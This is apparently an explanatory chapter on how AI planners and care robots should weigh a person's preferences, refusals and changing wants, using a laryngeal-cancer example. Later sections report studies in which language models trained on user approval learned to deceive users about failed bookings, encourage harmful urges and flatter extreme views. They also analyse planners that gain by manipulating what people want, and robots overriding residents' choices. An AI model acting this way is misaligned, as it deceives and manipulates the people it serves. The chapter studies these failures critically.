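Without asking, the planner chooses surgery, because it scores 0.8 × 5.4 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.92. If it could first learn how she weighs health against other things, it would choose surgery in the first case and radiation in the second, for an average of 0.8 × 5.4 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.12. Asking is therefore worth 0.20 quality-adjusted years, or about 73 days.

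All of this value comes from the one case in five where the answer changes the plan and saves her a full healthy year. If the lower weight were 0.7 instead of 0.5, surgery would be better either way, and asking would be worth nothing for this decision. Asking is worth most when the two treatments look about equally good to the planner. With these two weights, that happens when the probability that her weight is 0.9 is about 0.42, and an accurate answer is then worth about 0.58 years.

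Zitovsky and colleagues describe three ways to act on uncertain weights, which here lead to different treatments. Using the average weight leads to surgery, as does choosing the treatment most likely to be best for her. Guarding against the worst plausible weight leads to radiation, since surgery might be worth only 3. Once the planner knows her weight, all three lead to the same treatment.

Real answers are less reliable. Suppose the planner offers her ten years without speech or seven with it, and she picks the option she really prefers 88% of the time, as in the noisy-choice example. One answer is worth only about 16 days. Two answers are worth about 51 days, because the planner can require both to favour speech before it switches to radiation. A third adds about three days. These figures assume that her mistakes are independent. If she misunderstands life without a larynx, she may make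 the same mistake each time, and explaining the facts will help more than another question.

Asking also has drawbacks. If it delays treatment and so lowers the chance of survival under both plans, an accurate answer is still worth having unless that chance falls by more than about 2.2 percentage points. For a planner that makes many small decisions, the patient's time matters more. If there is a one in five chance that her answer would change the plan, and the change would gain her one healthy hour, asking gains her 12 minutes on average, and she may reasonably prefer that the planner decide without asking.

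## When the person refuses the plan

A robot in assisted housing reminds a resident to take her medicine. She postpones the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she hasn't taken the medicine. She may have forgotten, or she may not want it.

### The medication dilemma

Machine ethics researchers have studied many versions of this situation. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated one in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*. When a resident misses a dose, their robot can alert an off-site care worker at once, which protects the resident's health but takes the decision away from her. It can also record the missed dose and reset its timer, leaving the care worker to find the record in a later review, or it can remind the resident again.

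Another reminder is useful partly because her response helps show why she missed the dose. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she forgot and a 30% chance that she doesn't want the medicine. Each further reminder works 80% of the time if she forgot, and never if she doesn't want the medicine. After one more ignored reminder, the chance that she forgot falls to 32%, and after two it falls to 9%. By then, reminding her again mostly puts pressure on her. A robot that can hold a conversation should ask her why she missed the dose.

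The simulated robot has two rules: it must obey the resident, and it must report anyone who acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. It can break a rule if an experienced care worker's judgements of similar cases support doing so and the action fits the robot's "character". This character has three settings, which control how much it favours autonomy, how much it favours well-being, and how much risk it accepts. Recording a missed dose scores 0.5 for autonomy, and alerting the care worker scores −0.7, the same as disobeying the resident.

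Ramanayake and Nallur tested four robot characters. When the medicine was insulin, or a blood pressure drug after two missed doses, all four alerted the care worker as soon as the resident broke her promise. They behaved differently when the medicine was a painkiller.

| Robot's character | No earlier missed doses | Two earlier missed doses |
|---|---|---|
| Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Keeps reminding | Keeps reminding |
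| Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Records after two more reminders | Records after one more reminder |
| Moderate on all three settings | Records after two more reminders | Keeps reminding |
| Favours well-being, accepts risk | Reminds again, then alerts | Alerts at once |

Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour from 1 to 5. The only rating below 3 was a 2 for the moderate robot that kept nagging about a painkiller. But the ethicists had to take each robot's character, its rules and the care worker's opinion into account, so the high ratings don't show that the robots treated the resident well. The simulated resident also had no reasons for her behaviour, because she followed a script in which she never took the medicine.

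For a planner that serves one person, the main flaw is that the care facility chooses the robot's character. The resident could choose it herself, for example by asking the robot to nag her about insulin but not about painkillers. Even then, three settings may be too few. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that no setting makes the robot stricter about a painkiller than about a blood pressure drug, though a resident who fears pain more than a stroke might want that.

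### What residents and staff want

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked people in a Swiss nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. They recruited five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

All the groups agreed that if a resident refuses therapy, her autonomy should come before care. Everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade her first. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". Therapists also wanted the robot to tell them when a resident refused so they could step in.

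Some residents who want to walk back to their rooms alone can't judge the danger, and one caregiver said that safety comes first in such cases. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify staff.

Notifying staff is a reasonable compromise, but it takes away some of the resident's privacy. One resident said he trusted the robot to keep what he told it confidential, while caregivers wanted to hear about residents' physical and mental condition. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend asking for consent before the robot shares such information. Ramanayake and Nallur score an alert at −0.7, which may therefore be about right for a resident who values her privacy but too harsh for one who is glad that somebody checks on her.

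The study covers a single nursing home. Missing a therapy session is also much less dangerous than missing insulin, so people who put autonomy first in the therapy case might not do so if the resident could die.

### A refusal as evidence

Suppose the planner in the voice case hasn't asked the patient for her weight. It still assigns an 80% chance to her weight being 0.9 and a 20% chance to it being 0.5. It therefore recommends surgery, by 4.92 to 4, but the patient refuses.

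An expected-utility planner treats her refusal as evidence about her weight. Suppose a patient with a weight of 0.9 would refuse surgery by mistake 10% of the time, and a patient with a weight of 0.5 would refuse it 90% of the time. The chance of a refusal is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, of which patients with the higher weight account for 0.08. The chance that her weight is 0.9 therefore falls from 80% to 0.08/0.26, or about 31%, and her expected weight falls from 0.82 to 0.62. Surgery now scores 3.74, and the planner defers to her by switching to radiation.

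If the planner assumes that patients make more mistakes, the same refusal has less effect.

| Assumed chance that she chooses wrongly | Chance that her weight is 0.9, after she refuses | Surgery | Radiation | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Radiation |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 3.74 | 4 | Radiation |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 4.52 | 4 | Surgery |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.92 | 4 | Surgery |

The planner defers only if it assumes she chooses wrongly less than about 15% of the time. That limit depends on the planner's initial confidence. If it had initially given a 95% chance to the weight of 0.9, the limit would be about 4%.

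Refusing again may not help her much. At an error rate of 30%, a second refusal still leaves surgery barely ahead, at 4.02. A third lowers it to 3.57, but only if her mistakes are independent, as with repeated questions.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) presents a similar calculation for a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. A robot that is uncertain what the human wants has a reason to wait if the human is reasonably rational. In the voice case, operating is worth 4.92. Letting the patient decide is worth 5.12 if she never errs, 4.99 if she errs 10% of the time and 4.72 if she errs 30% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice always depends on only five statistics.

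### Obedience and wrong models

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive a series of orders from a person who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot always obeys, while the other uses the orders to estimate what she wants and then acts on its estimate.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on its average estimate of her preferences is always at least as good for her as blind obedience. Blind obedience is optimal only if she never errs. The more error-prone she is, the more she eventually gains from a robot that sometimes disobeys, though the robot learns her preferences more slowly because her orders are less informative.

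But Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model omits something the person cares about obeys too rarely, and that she may be better off with a robot that always obeys. Ruth, the swimmer, would have this problem if the planner's model didn't include swimming. The planner could then explain her refusal of surgery only as a mistake or as a sign that she cares a lot about speech. If the model also assumed that her weight for a year without speech is between 0.75 and 0.95, surgery would be better at every weight it considered, and the plan wouldn't change however often she refused.

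Including irrelevant features is a safer mistake, since it makes the robot obey more often than it should. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot a more complex model when in doubt.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a more obedient way to estimate what the person wants: choose the preferences that would make her orders most likely, ignoring how plausible those preferences seemed beforehand. In the voice case, a refusal is more likely from a patient with a weight of 0.5, whether the error rate is 10% or 30%, so the planner would settle on 0.5 and choose radiation. They show that a robot using this method acts the same way even if it misjudges how often the person makes errors. The robot should also follow nearly all first orders, so if it often disobeys early on, that is a sign that its model is missing something.

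They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### The right to refuse

So far, how much the patient's refusal counts depends on the designer's estimate of how often patients choose wrongly. Her behaviour can't show whether that estimate is right because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants. A designer who thinks patients are often confused will build a planner that often overrides them. If the designer is wrong, patients can't correct the planner by objecting, because it will treat their objections as further confusion.

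A right to refuse avoids this problem. The planner can explain the survival figures and ask the patient to reconsider, but it doesn't arrange surgery without her consent, even if surgery scores 4.52 and radiation scores 4. The planner then defers to her in the full sense, because it follows her choice while its own estimate still favours surgery.

The best argument for a patient's right to refuse surgery is that it would be done to her body and she would have to live with the result. This gives her the authority to decide even if she isn't a particularly good judge of her own interests. The right also has a practical use, because a patient who knows the planner may overrule her has a reason to hide her doubts or avoid treatment. If she does, the planner loses the information it needs to help her.

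The right to refuse may reduce average well-being. With an error rate of 30%, letting the patient decide is worth 4.72 healthy years instead of 4.92, a loss of about 72 days. But this comparison assumes forced surgery is as good for her as surgery she accepts. If being forced is as bad for her as losing just over half a healthy year, following her refusal is better for her even by the planner's estimate.

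A designer could include in the objective the loss a person suffers when the planner overrides their refusal, or add a reward for agency, a person's continuing ability to form goals and act on them. But a large enough gain in health would still outweigh either one. Someone who believes in a right to refuse thinks the planner shouldn't make this trade at all.

### When to override a refusal

Zhong and Schmiedel define paternalism as infringing on someone's freedom in order to benefit or protect them. The case for it is strongest when the person lacks important information or can't make the decision.

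Suppose a patient refuses surgery because she thinks her tumour is harmless. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies an AI and a human who each see only part of the situation. An AI that sees everything the human sees has no reason to defer to her. The planner has the patient's scans and the survival statistics, but it can't observe how much her voice matters to her, so this result doesn't support overriding her.

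The planner can usually tell her what she is missing, so her error about a tumour doesn't justify removing her larynx over her refusal while she is awake and able to listen. Overriding her for lack of information is justified only if there is no time to inform her and she would very probably accept the treatment if she knew. Even then, the planner should choose something reversible if it can.

However, telling her more doesn't guarantee that an expected-utility planner will defer to her more often. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, simple attempts to encourage deference by changing what each side knows can backfire. This is another reason not to make her right to refuse depend on the planner's calculation.

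Impaired capacity is a better reason to override someone. Roughly, a person has the capacity to make a decision if she can understand the relevant facts, weigh them and communicate a choice. In an example from Milli and colleagues, a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual mode by accident. A resident with severe dementia who refuses insulin may be in a similar position to the child.

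The planner must not treat disagreement as proof of incapacity, or the right to refuse would protect only people who agree with the planner. Someone independent of the planner should assess whether the person has the capacity to make the specific decision at hand. A person may be unable to judge the danger of missing insulin but able to decide whether to go to therapy. If she lacks capacity for a decision, the planner should follow what she wanted when she could still make it, if that is known.

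In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) argue that robots should sometimes disobey, as guide dogs do when their handler gives an unsafe command. In their example, Mohammed has respiratory problems and depression and lives in a care home that forbids smoking. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag, which may contain cigarettes. The robot offers him chewing gum. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants to smoke, refuses, and suggests meditation or talking to a nurse.

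The example gives only weak support for paternalism. Paster and colleagues admit that they assume Mohammed shares the goal of protecting his health, although he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his. They also admit that the bag might contain a phone he wants to use to relax. Nothing in the example suggests that he can't make decisions. The home's ban on smoking might justify the refusal, but it would do so whether or not smoking was bad for him.

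Refusing to fetch something also interferes with a person much less than treating them against their will. Mohammed can ask someone else for the bag, but a patient can't get her larynx back after surgeons remove it. So a robot may need only a modest reason to decline a request, but a planner needs a much stronger one to impose surgery.

### Constraints and penalties

A designer can treat the right to refuse as a hard constraint, which removes surgery from the available plans unless the patient consents. Or the designer can subtract a penalty from the score of any plan the patient has refused.

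With an error rate of 30%, surgery still scores 0.52 higher than radiation after she refuses it, so a penalty of 1 is enough to make the planner choose radiation. But if survivors live for thirty years instead of ten, all the scores triple, surgery's lead grows to 1.55, and the planner operates despite the penalty. With any finite penalty, the planner will override her refusal if surgery's lead is large enough.

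An infinite penalty for going against her wishes isn't a good substitute for a constraint either. If the planner can never be certain what she wants, every treatment has some chance of incurring the penalty, so every treatment's expected score is infinitely bad. The constraint should instead depend on something the planner can check, such as whether her consent is on record.

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) compares a constraint with a penalty in simulations of a robot that receives requests, some of them unsafe. The robot can comply, refuse in one of four ways, ask for clarification or suggest an alternative. One version uses action masking, which prevents the robot from choosing to comply when the risk is high. Another sets a budget for safety violations and adjusts a penalty during training to keep the average within that budget.

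Masking eliminated unsafe compliance and damaged trust less than the penalty did. The penalty made the robot conservative and less effective at its tasks. The trust levels came from a model based on people's ratings of written scenarios, so the study doesn't show how people would react to living with such a robot. The robot in the study also refuses a person's requests, whereas in the voice case the person refuses the planner's. But the technical choice is the same, and a budget is a poor way to protect a right to refuse. If the planner may override 1% of refusals, it will tend to do so where surgery scores furthest above the alternatives, and those may be the cases where the patient feels most strongly.

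A hard constraint also has weaknesses. If the rule only forbids operating after a refusal, the planner can raise its score by never asking, so the rule must require consent. The planner may also keep asking until the patient gives in, like the robots that never stopped reminding the resident about her painkiller, so the designer should limit how often the planner can raise the same question without new information. The constraint needs an exception for people who lack capacity, and the designer has to decide who can invoke it.

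### Counterfactual harm

Even if a patient consents to treatment, she may care whether the treatment itself could make her worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a way to measure this. They compare how well off the person is with how well off she would have been under a default action, such as no treatment:

harm = E[ max(0, U(default) − U(action)) ]

As before, U is utility and E is an average over chances. Because of the maximum, only cases in which the action leaves her worse off count as harm. Benefit is the same average with the two utilities swapped. The action's expected utility minus the default's always equals the benefit minus the harm.

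The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A drastic drug cures 80% and kills the others.

| Result | Gentle drug | Drastic drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who survive only because of the drug | 30% | 40% |
| Patients who die only because of the drug | 0% | 10% |

A planner that considers only the number of survivors is indifferent between the two drugs. Richens and colleagues say doctors would favour the gentle one because it never kills anyone who would have recovered without it. They represent this preference by subtracting λ × harm from the person's utility, where λ measures how strongly the planner avoids harm. At any λ above 0, the planner chooses the gentle drug.

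Penalising harm is different from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has made a risky investment, and her AI assistant can scale it up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variation in her return never chooses that trade. If its penalty is high enough, it cancels the investment instead, even though the trade would have increased her return whatever happened. An assistant that penalises harm never reduces her expected return, because it doesn't count losses she would have suffered anyway.

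Richens and colleagues also prove that planners that cannot reason about what would have happened will sometimes cause needless harm. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their result covers any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and its actual outcome. If the person's utility depends enough on outcomes, and the planner has a default action and at least two others, there is always some change in the environment after which maximising that objective can lead to a strictly harmful action, even if the planner is retrained in the new environment.

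This is less alarming than it sounds if the planner maximises the patient's true expected utility. No other action can have a higher expected utility than the one it chooses, so its choice can be strictly harmful only if there is a tie, as with the two drugs. The theorem doesn't show how often such changes happen. A more practical worry is that the planner might cause a lot of harm for a very small gain.

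Their drug-dose demonstration illustrates this worry. They used a model of how patients' symptoms respond to the drug aripiprazole, drawn from a meta-analysis of randomised trials, and measured harm relative to taking no drug. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With a λ of 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A modest dose reduction could remove 90% of the expected harm while losing only 2% of the improvement.

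That would be an excellent trade if the figures are right. But nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so the estimate of harm depends on the model's assumptions about how a patient's two outcomes are related. Utility in the demonstration also includes only the reduction in symptoms, not side effects.

### Objections to counterfactual harm

*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) contrasts this approach with an interventionist one, which uses only outcomes that an experiment can measure. On the interventionist view, a treatment harms a patient if people who share her relevant characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. On this view, neither drug in the example harms anyone, since each raises the survival rate from 50% to 80%.

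In the voice case, the counterfactual measure depends heavily on facts nobody can observe. Suppose the patient's weight is known to be 0.9 and the default is radiation, which she has chosen. Surgery scores 5.4 and radiation 4, but the harm of surgery still depends on whether the people who would survive it are the same people who would survive radiation.

| Assumption about survivors | Harm of surgery, in healthy years | Surgery's score with a λ of 1 |
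|---|---|---|
| Everyone who would survive radiation would survive surgery | 0.4 | 5 |
| Surviving one is unrelated to surviving the other | 1.84 | 3.56 |
| Nobody would survive both | 4 | 1.4 |

All three assumptions fit the same survival rates of 60% and 40%. Under the first, the planner still chooses surgery, and under the other two it chooses radiation. A randomized trial of the two treatments, however large, could not show which assumption is true. The third is medically implausible, but a designer would need further evidence to choose between the first two.

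Sarvet and Stensrud also point out that if policy-makers give extra weight to counterfactual harm, in general "more people will die". Suppose the drastic drug improves and cures 82% of patients. With a λ of 1, it scores 0.82 − 0.09 = 0.73, against 0.8 for the gentle drug. The planner chooses the gentle drug, and two more patients in every hundred die. A defender of the extra weight can reply that a death caused by treatment is worse than one caused by disease. But no patient will find out which kind of death the policy spared her, so nobody can check the policy's results directly. Sarvet and Stensrud don't endorse either approach.

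In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (December 2025) raise a different objection, using made-up figures for the treatment of latent tuberculosis. They rank six possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1), chance 1/6 | Latent tuberculosis (4), chance 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), chance 1/2 | Cure with side effects (5), chance 1/2 |
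| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), chance 5/6 | Cure without side effects (6), chance 1/6 |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A planner that switches whenever benefit is at least as likely as harm would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones. But at least two-thirds of patients do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so the planner would then return to no treatment.

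This is a serious problem for rules that count how many people a treatment harms, but not for Richens and colleagues' rule, which also depends on how much worse off people are. The default causes no harm relative to itself, so under their rule the planner switches only if expected utility rises by more than λ times the harm. Since every switch raises expected utility, the planner can't return to where it started.

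But the example reveals another weakness of their rule. If the utilities are the ranks from 1 to 6, all three treatments have an expected utility of 3.5 and every switch harms someone, so the planner sticks with whichever treatment is the default. An interventionist planner would treat the three as equally good. Its ranking can't go in a circle either, but it depends heavily on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud give two sets of utilities that put the six outcomes in the same order but the three treatments in opposite orders.

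For a planner with one patient, the interventionist approach is the better starting point because the patient and her doctors can check it against trial results. She may still care about what causes a bad outcome, and the planner can ask her. If she prefers the gentle drug to one that might itself kill her but has a slightly higher survival rate, that preference belongs in her utility, just as a dislike of surgery does. A designer who chose a general λ would only be guessing at her preference.

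Counterfactual harm also can't replace the right to refuse. Suppose the planner arranges surgery against the patient's will. She lives for ten years with a weight of 0.9, and radiation would have failed. By Richens and colleagues' measure, the planner has benefited her and done no harm, yet she has lost her larynx without her consent. The designer should therefore keep consent as a constraint and use any measure of harm only to choose among plans she is willing to accept.

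## When the person's wants will change

Consent protects what a patient wants on the day she gives it. A year later she may want something else, and what a planner should do then depends on why her wants changed. People's wants change with age and mood whatever the planner does. They also change because of how a plan turns out, as when a patient gets used to living without normal speech. A planner that talks to someone every day can also change what she wants by what it tells her.

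### Wants that change by themselves

*Constructive Alignment* collects psychological evidence that preferences shift even when nobody is trying to shift them. Adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older people care more about close relationships and emotional stability. Hunger changes how people judge risk. Many people plan to wait for a larger reward, then take a smaller one when it becomes available sooner.

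A planner can treat slow changes in a person's wants much like changes in health. It predicts how her weights will change and scores each year by the weights she will have then. An ambitious thirty-year-old who expects to care more about her family at fifty would probably not want a planner to fill her fifties with work.

Short-lived changes are harder. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. If Alice is just hungry, the assistant should follow her earlier instruction, because she gave it for exactly this situation. But it should follow the new request if she has decided over several months that she worries too much about food. The assistant can't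 tell from the request alone which is true. It could suggest that she wait an hour, which would be only a minor inconvenience if she really has changed her mind.

### Wants that change because of the outcome

Suppose the voice patient gives a year without speech a weight of 0.5. Surgery then scores 3 and radiation 4. But if she has surgery and survives, she will get used to living without speech and raise the weight to 0.8. Surgery would have scored 4.8 with that weight, so she will think it was the right treatment. If she has radiation, she will never get used to living without speech, so her weight will stay at 0.5 and she will think radiation was the right treatment.

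People who live with a disability or a long illness often rate their lives higher than healthy people expect to rate theirs in the same condition. They may learn new ways of doing things, think about the loss less often, and come to care about different activities. Some may also use the scale differently, calling a day "good" that they would once have called average, which raises their ratings without making their lives any better.

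The evidence for adaptation to laryngeal cancer is weaker. Upton and colleagues' two surveys described the loss of voice differently, so they can't settle the question. Hamilton and colleagues' patients gave lower weights than staff did, although adaptation should make patients' weights higher. Both comparisons are between different groups of people, so neither shows how one patient's weight changes after surgery. A designer shouldn't assume a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 without better evidence.

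Making a choice can also change what people want. According to *Constructive Alignment*, people often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, mainly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A patient who struggled to decide between surgery and radiation may therefore be satisfied with whichever she chooses, so her satisfaction is weak evidence that she chose well.

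Health services face a related dispute when they decide which treatments to fund. They can take quality-of-life weights from patients with a condition or from the public, who imagine having it. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses the public's preferences. The usual argument for this is that the public pays for the health service and anyone might need it. The argument for using patients' weights is that patients know what the condition is like, while other people may think only about what they would lose.

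Patients' weights don't always favour patients. Suppose patients give a condition a weight of 0.8 and the public gives it 0.5. Curing it for ten years gains 2 QALYs by the patients' weight and 5 by the public's, so the patients' weight makes a cure look less valuable. But keeping someone alive with the condition for ten years gains 8 QALYs by the patients' weight and 5 by the public's.

Most of the reasons for using the public's weights don't apply to a planner for one patient, because it isn't dividing a public budget. It still has to choose between the weights the patient gives now and those she will give later.

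### Whose weight to use

The argument for using her present weight is that she is the one who has to consent. If she has radiation, the person with a weight of 0.8 will never exist, so that person can't complain that the planner ignored her. The argument against it is that she may be wrong about what life without speech would be like. If the planner informs her and asks again, she may raise her weight. But she may also accept that she would get used to not speaking and still refuse, because she doesn't want to become someone who no longer minds it. That preference doesn't rest on a mistake, so more information can't correct it.

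Her later self also has a strong claim, since she would live through those years and know what they were like. If the planner scores each year by the weight she holds in that year, the result depends on how fast she adapts. Suppose her weight stays at 0.5 for two years after surgery and then rises to 0.8. A survivor's ten years are worth 2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.4, and surgery scores 0.6 × 7.4 = 4.44. Surgery still scores higher than radiation if she adapts within about 4.4 years.

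Relying on her later self is a problem because a plan can score well by turning her into someone who approves of it. If an operation also dulled her interest in other people, she might miss conversation so little that her weight rose to 0.95, and the extra damage would raise the operation's score.

A third possibility is to accept only plans that both selves endorse. Carroll and colleagues formalize this as "unambiguous desirability", which requires a plan's expected score to be at least as high as that of doing nothing, by every set of wants the person could come to have. Here the result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If it means leaving the cancer untreated, which we can score at 0, both treatments pass, and neither is better by both weights. If it means having radiation, surgery fails, because by her present weight surgery scores 3 and radiation scores 4.

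For a patient who can still decide, her present informed preference seems the best guide. She can consider the evidence on adaptation herself, without being overruled by a prediction about her future. If she is unconscious and nobody knows what she wanted, the planner can reasonably use the weight she would probably come to give each outcome instead.

### Why satisfaction rewards changing the person

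A planner can raise someone's satisfaction by helping her get what she wants or by getting her to want something easier. Suppose a teacher who has lost her larynx wants to teach again and rates her satisfaction with life at 5 out of 10. A year of rehabilitation has an even chance of making that possible, which would raise her satisfaction to 9, so the expected gain is 2. Talking her out of teaching takes a week and raises her satisfaction to 8, a gain of 3. A planner that maximises her satisfaction will therefore talk her out of teaching, even if it has no hidden goal of manipulating her.

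Carroll and colleagues study this problem by adding a changeable set of wants, θ (theta), to the Markov decision process. It covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including beliefs and emotions. An action now leads from one state and set of wants to another, with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and each θ has its own reward function. If the planner scores each step by the wants the person has at that step, it maximises

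E[ R(s₁, a₁; θ₁) + R(s₂, a₂; θ₂) + … ]

where R(s₁, a₁; θ₁) is the reward for the first state and action according to the person's wants at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward and compare it to what recommender systems do when they maximise clicks.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob gives this a reward of −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and gives each further showing 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the system's total reward is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and positive from the third. Over ten steps it gains 800 by making Bob a conspiracy theorist, which in his natural state he would hate to become.

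They also prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of wants, where the planner can switch her from one to the other but not back. If the average reward per step after the switch can be higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon every plan that maximises real-time reward makes the switch. Even a large initial loss of reward is eventually outweighed, because the switch happens only once and the higher reward continues.

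A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait gets an immediate click but reduces the user's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will show it. A longer horizon may prevent this, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

Scoring everything by the person's initial wants doesn't solve the problem either. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that maximises reward by his initial wants pushes him to become one. Becoming a poet changes his wants, and he now hates the life, which gives a reward of −10 per step by his new wants. The assistant keeps him writing anyway, because it still scores by his initial ones.

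Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the voice case, suppose the default is radiation and the patient's weight rises to 0.8 two years after surgery.

| Objective | Wants that count | Treatment chosen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | Surgery, 4.44 to 4 | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Surgery, 4.8 to 4 | Rewards any influence she comes to approve of |
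| Initial reward | Those she has now | Radiation, 4 to 3 | Can hold her to wants she would outgrow |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have under the default | Radiation, 4 to 3 | Gives up on helping her improve her wants |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, if the plan leaves them on their natural course | Radiation | Often allows little except the default |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one year ahead | Radiation, 0.4 to 0.3 | Can still favour quick, harmful influence |
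| Privileged reward | A set the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to say which set is correct |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set she could come to have | Radiation | Often allows only the default |

They conclude that each objective either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. Their analysis assumes the planner knows exactly how the person's wants will change, so the problem isn't a lack of knowledge. The mathematics also can't distinguish good influence from bad. If we replace the conspiracy theories with an unfamiliar kind of music that Bob grows to love, the numbers stay the same, but many people would be glad someone had introduced him to it.

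### Language models that learn from approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a language model learns from its users' approval. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that already had safety training, to produce more of what simulated users rated thumbs up and less of what they rated thumbs down. The tests covered about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

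| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | To encourage the urge |
| Booking travel | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Having made the choice and enjoyed it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

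Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with almost everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

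When the researchers let a model trained in the therapy setting reason in writing before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Either way, a designer shouldn't take a planner's stated concern for someone's welfare as evidence that its plan is good for that person.

The study had no real users, its conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and Williams and colleagues admit that the simulated feedback in the advice setting is unrealistic. In the therapy setting, the model mostly encouraged urges that users already had. The experiments show clearly that training on approval can produce manipulation, but they provide much less evidence that it changes what people want over months or years.

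Longer studies of real people are beginning to appear. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers asked 992 people to seek advice from a language model daily for five days. Some used a plain model, while others used one that remembered earlier conversations or had information from a survey about them. Several changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation, though personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The researchers didn't train the models on participants' approval, so the study doesn't test the mechanism in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Five days is also too short to show a lasting change in anyone's values.

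### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that an AI system in regular use will influence what people want, and tries to set limits on how. Its authors criticise unambiguous desirability because doing nothing always passes the test and in practice would often be the only thing that did. They propose to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being subject to constraints based on meta-preferences, which concern how a person's own wants should be allowed to change. There are five:

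- Inner coherence: the planner must not cause too much conflict between the person's passing wants, goals, long-term commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, she must not strongly wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: her wants must stay close to what they would have been under a baseline plan.
- Epistemic integrity: on average, the planner must not make her less accurate about the facts that shape her wants.
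- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the planner is about her wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement is not enough by itself, because Bob the conspiracy theorist is glad of what happened to him. The constraint on influence has to rule that case out. In simplified form it is

d(t) ≤ δ at every time t, and d(1) + d(2) + … + d(T) ≤ B

where d(t) is the distance between the wants she is expected to have under the plan and under the baseline, T is the last period, and δ and B are limits that the designer sets. The limit δ is supposed to control how fast her wants change, but as written it caps the distance itself, so even a very slow change would eventually break it.

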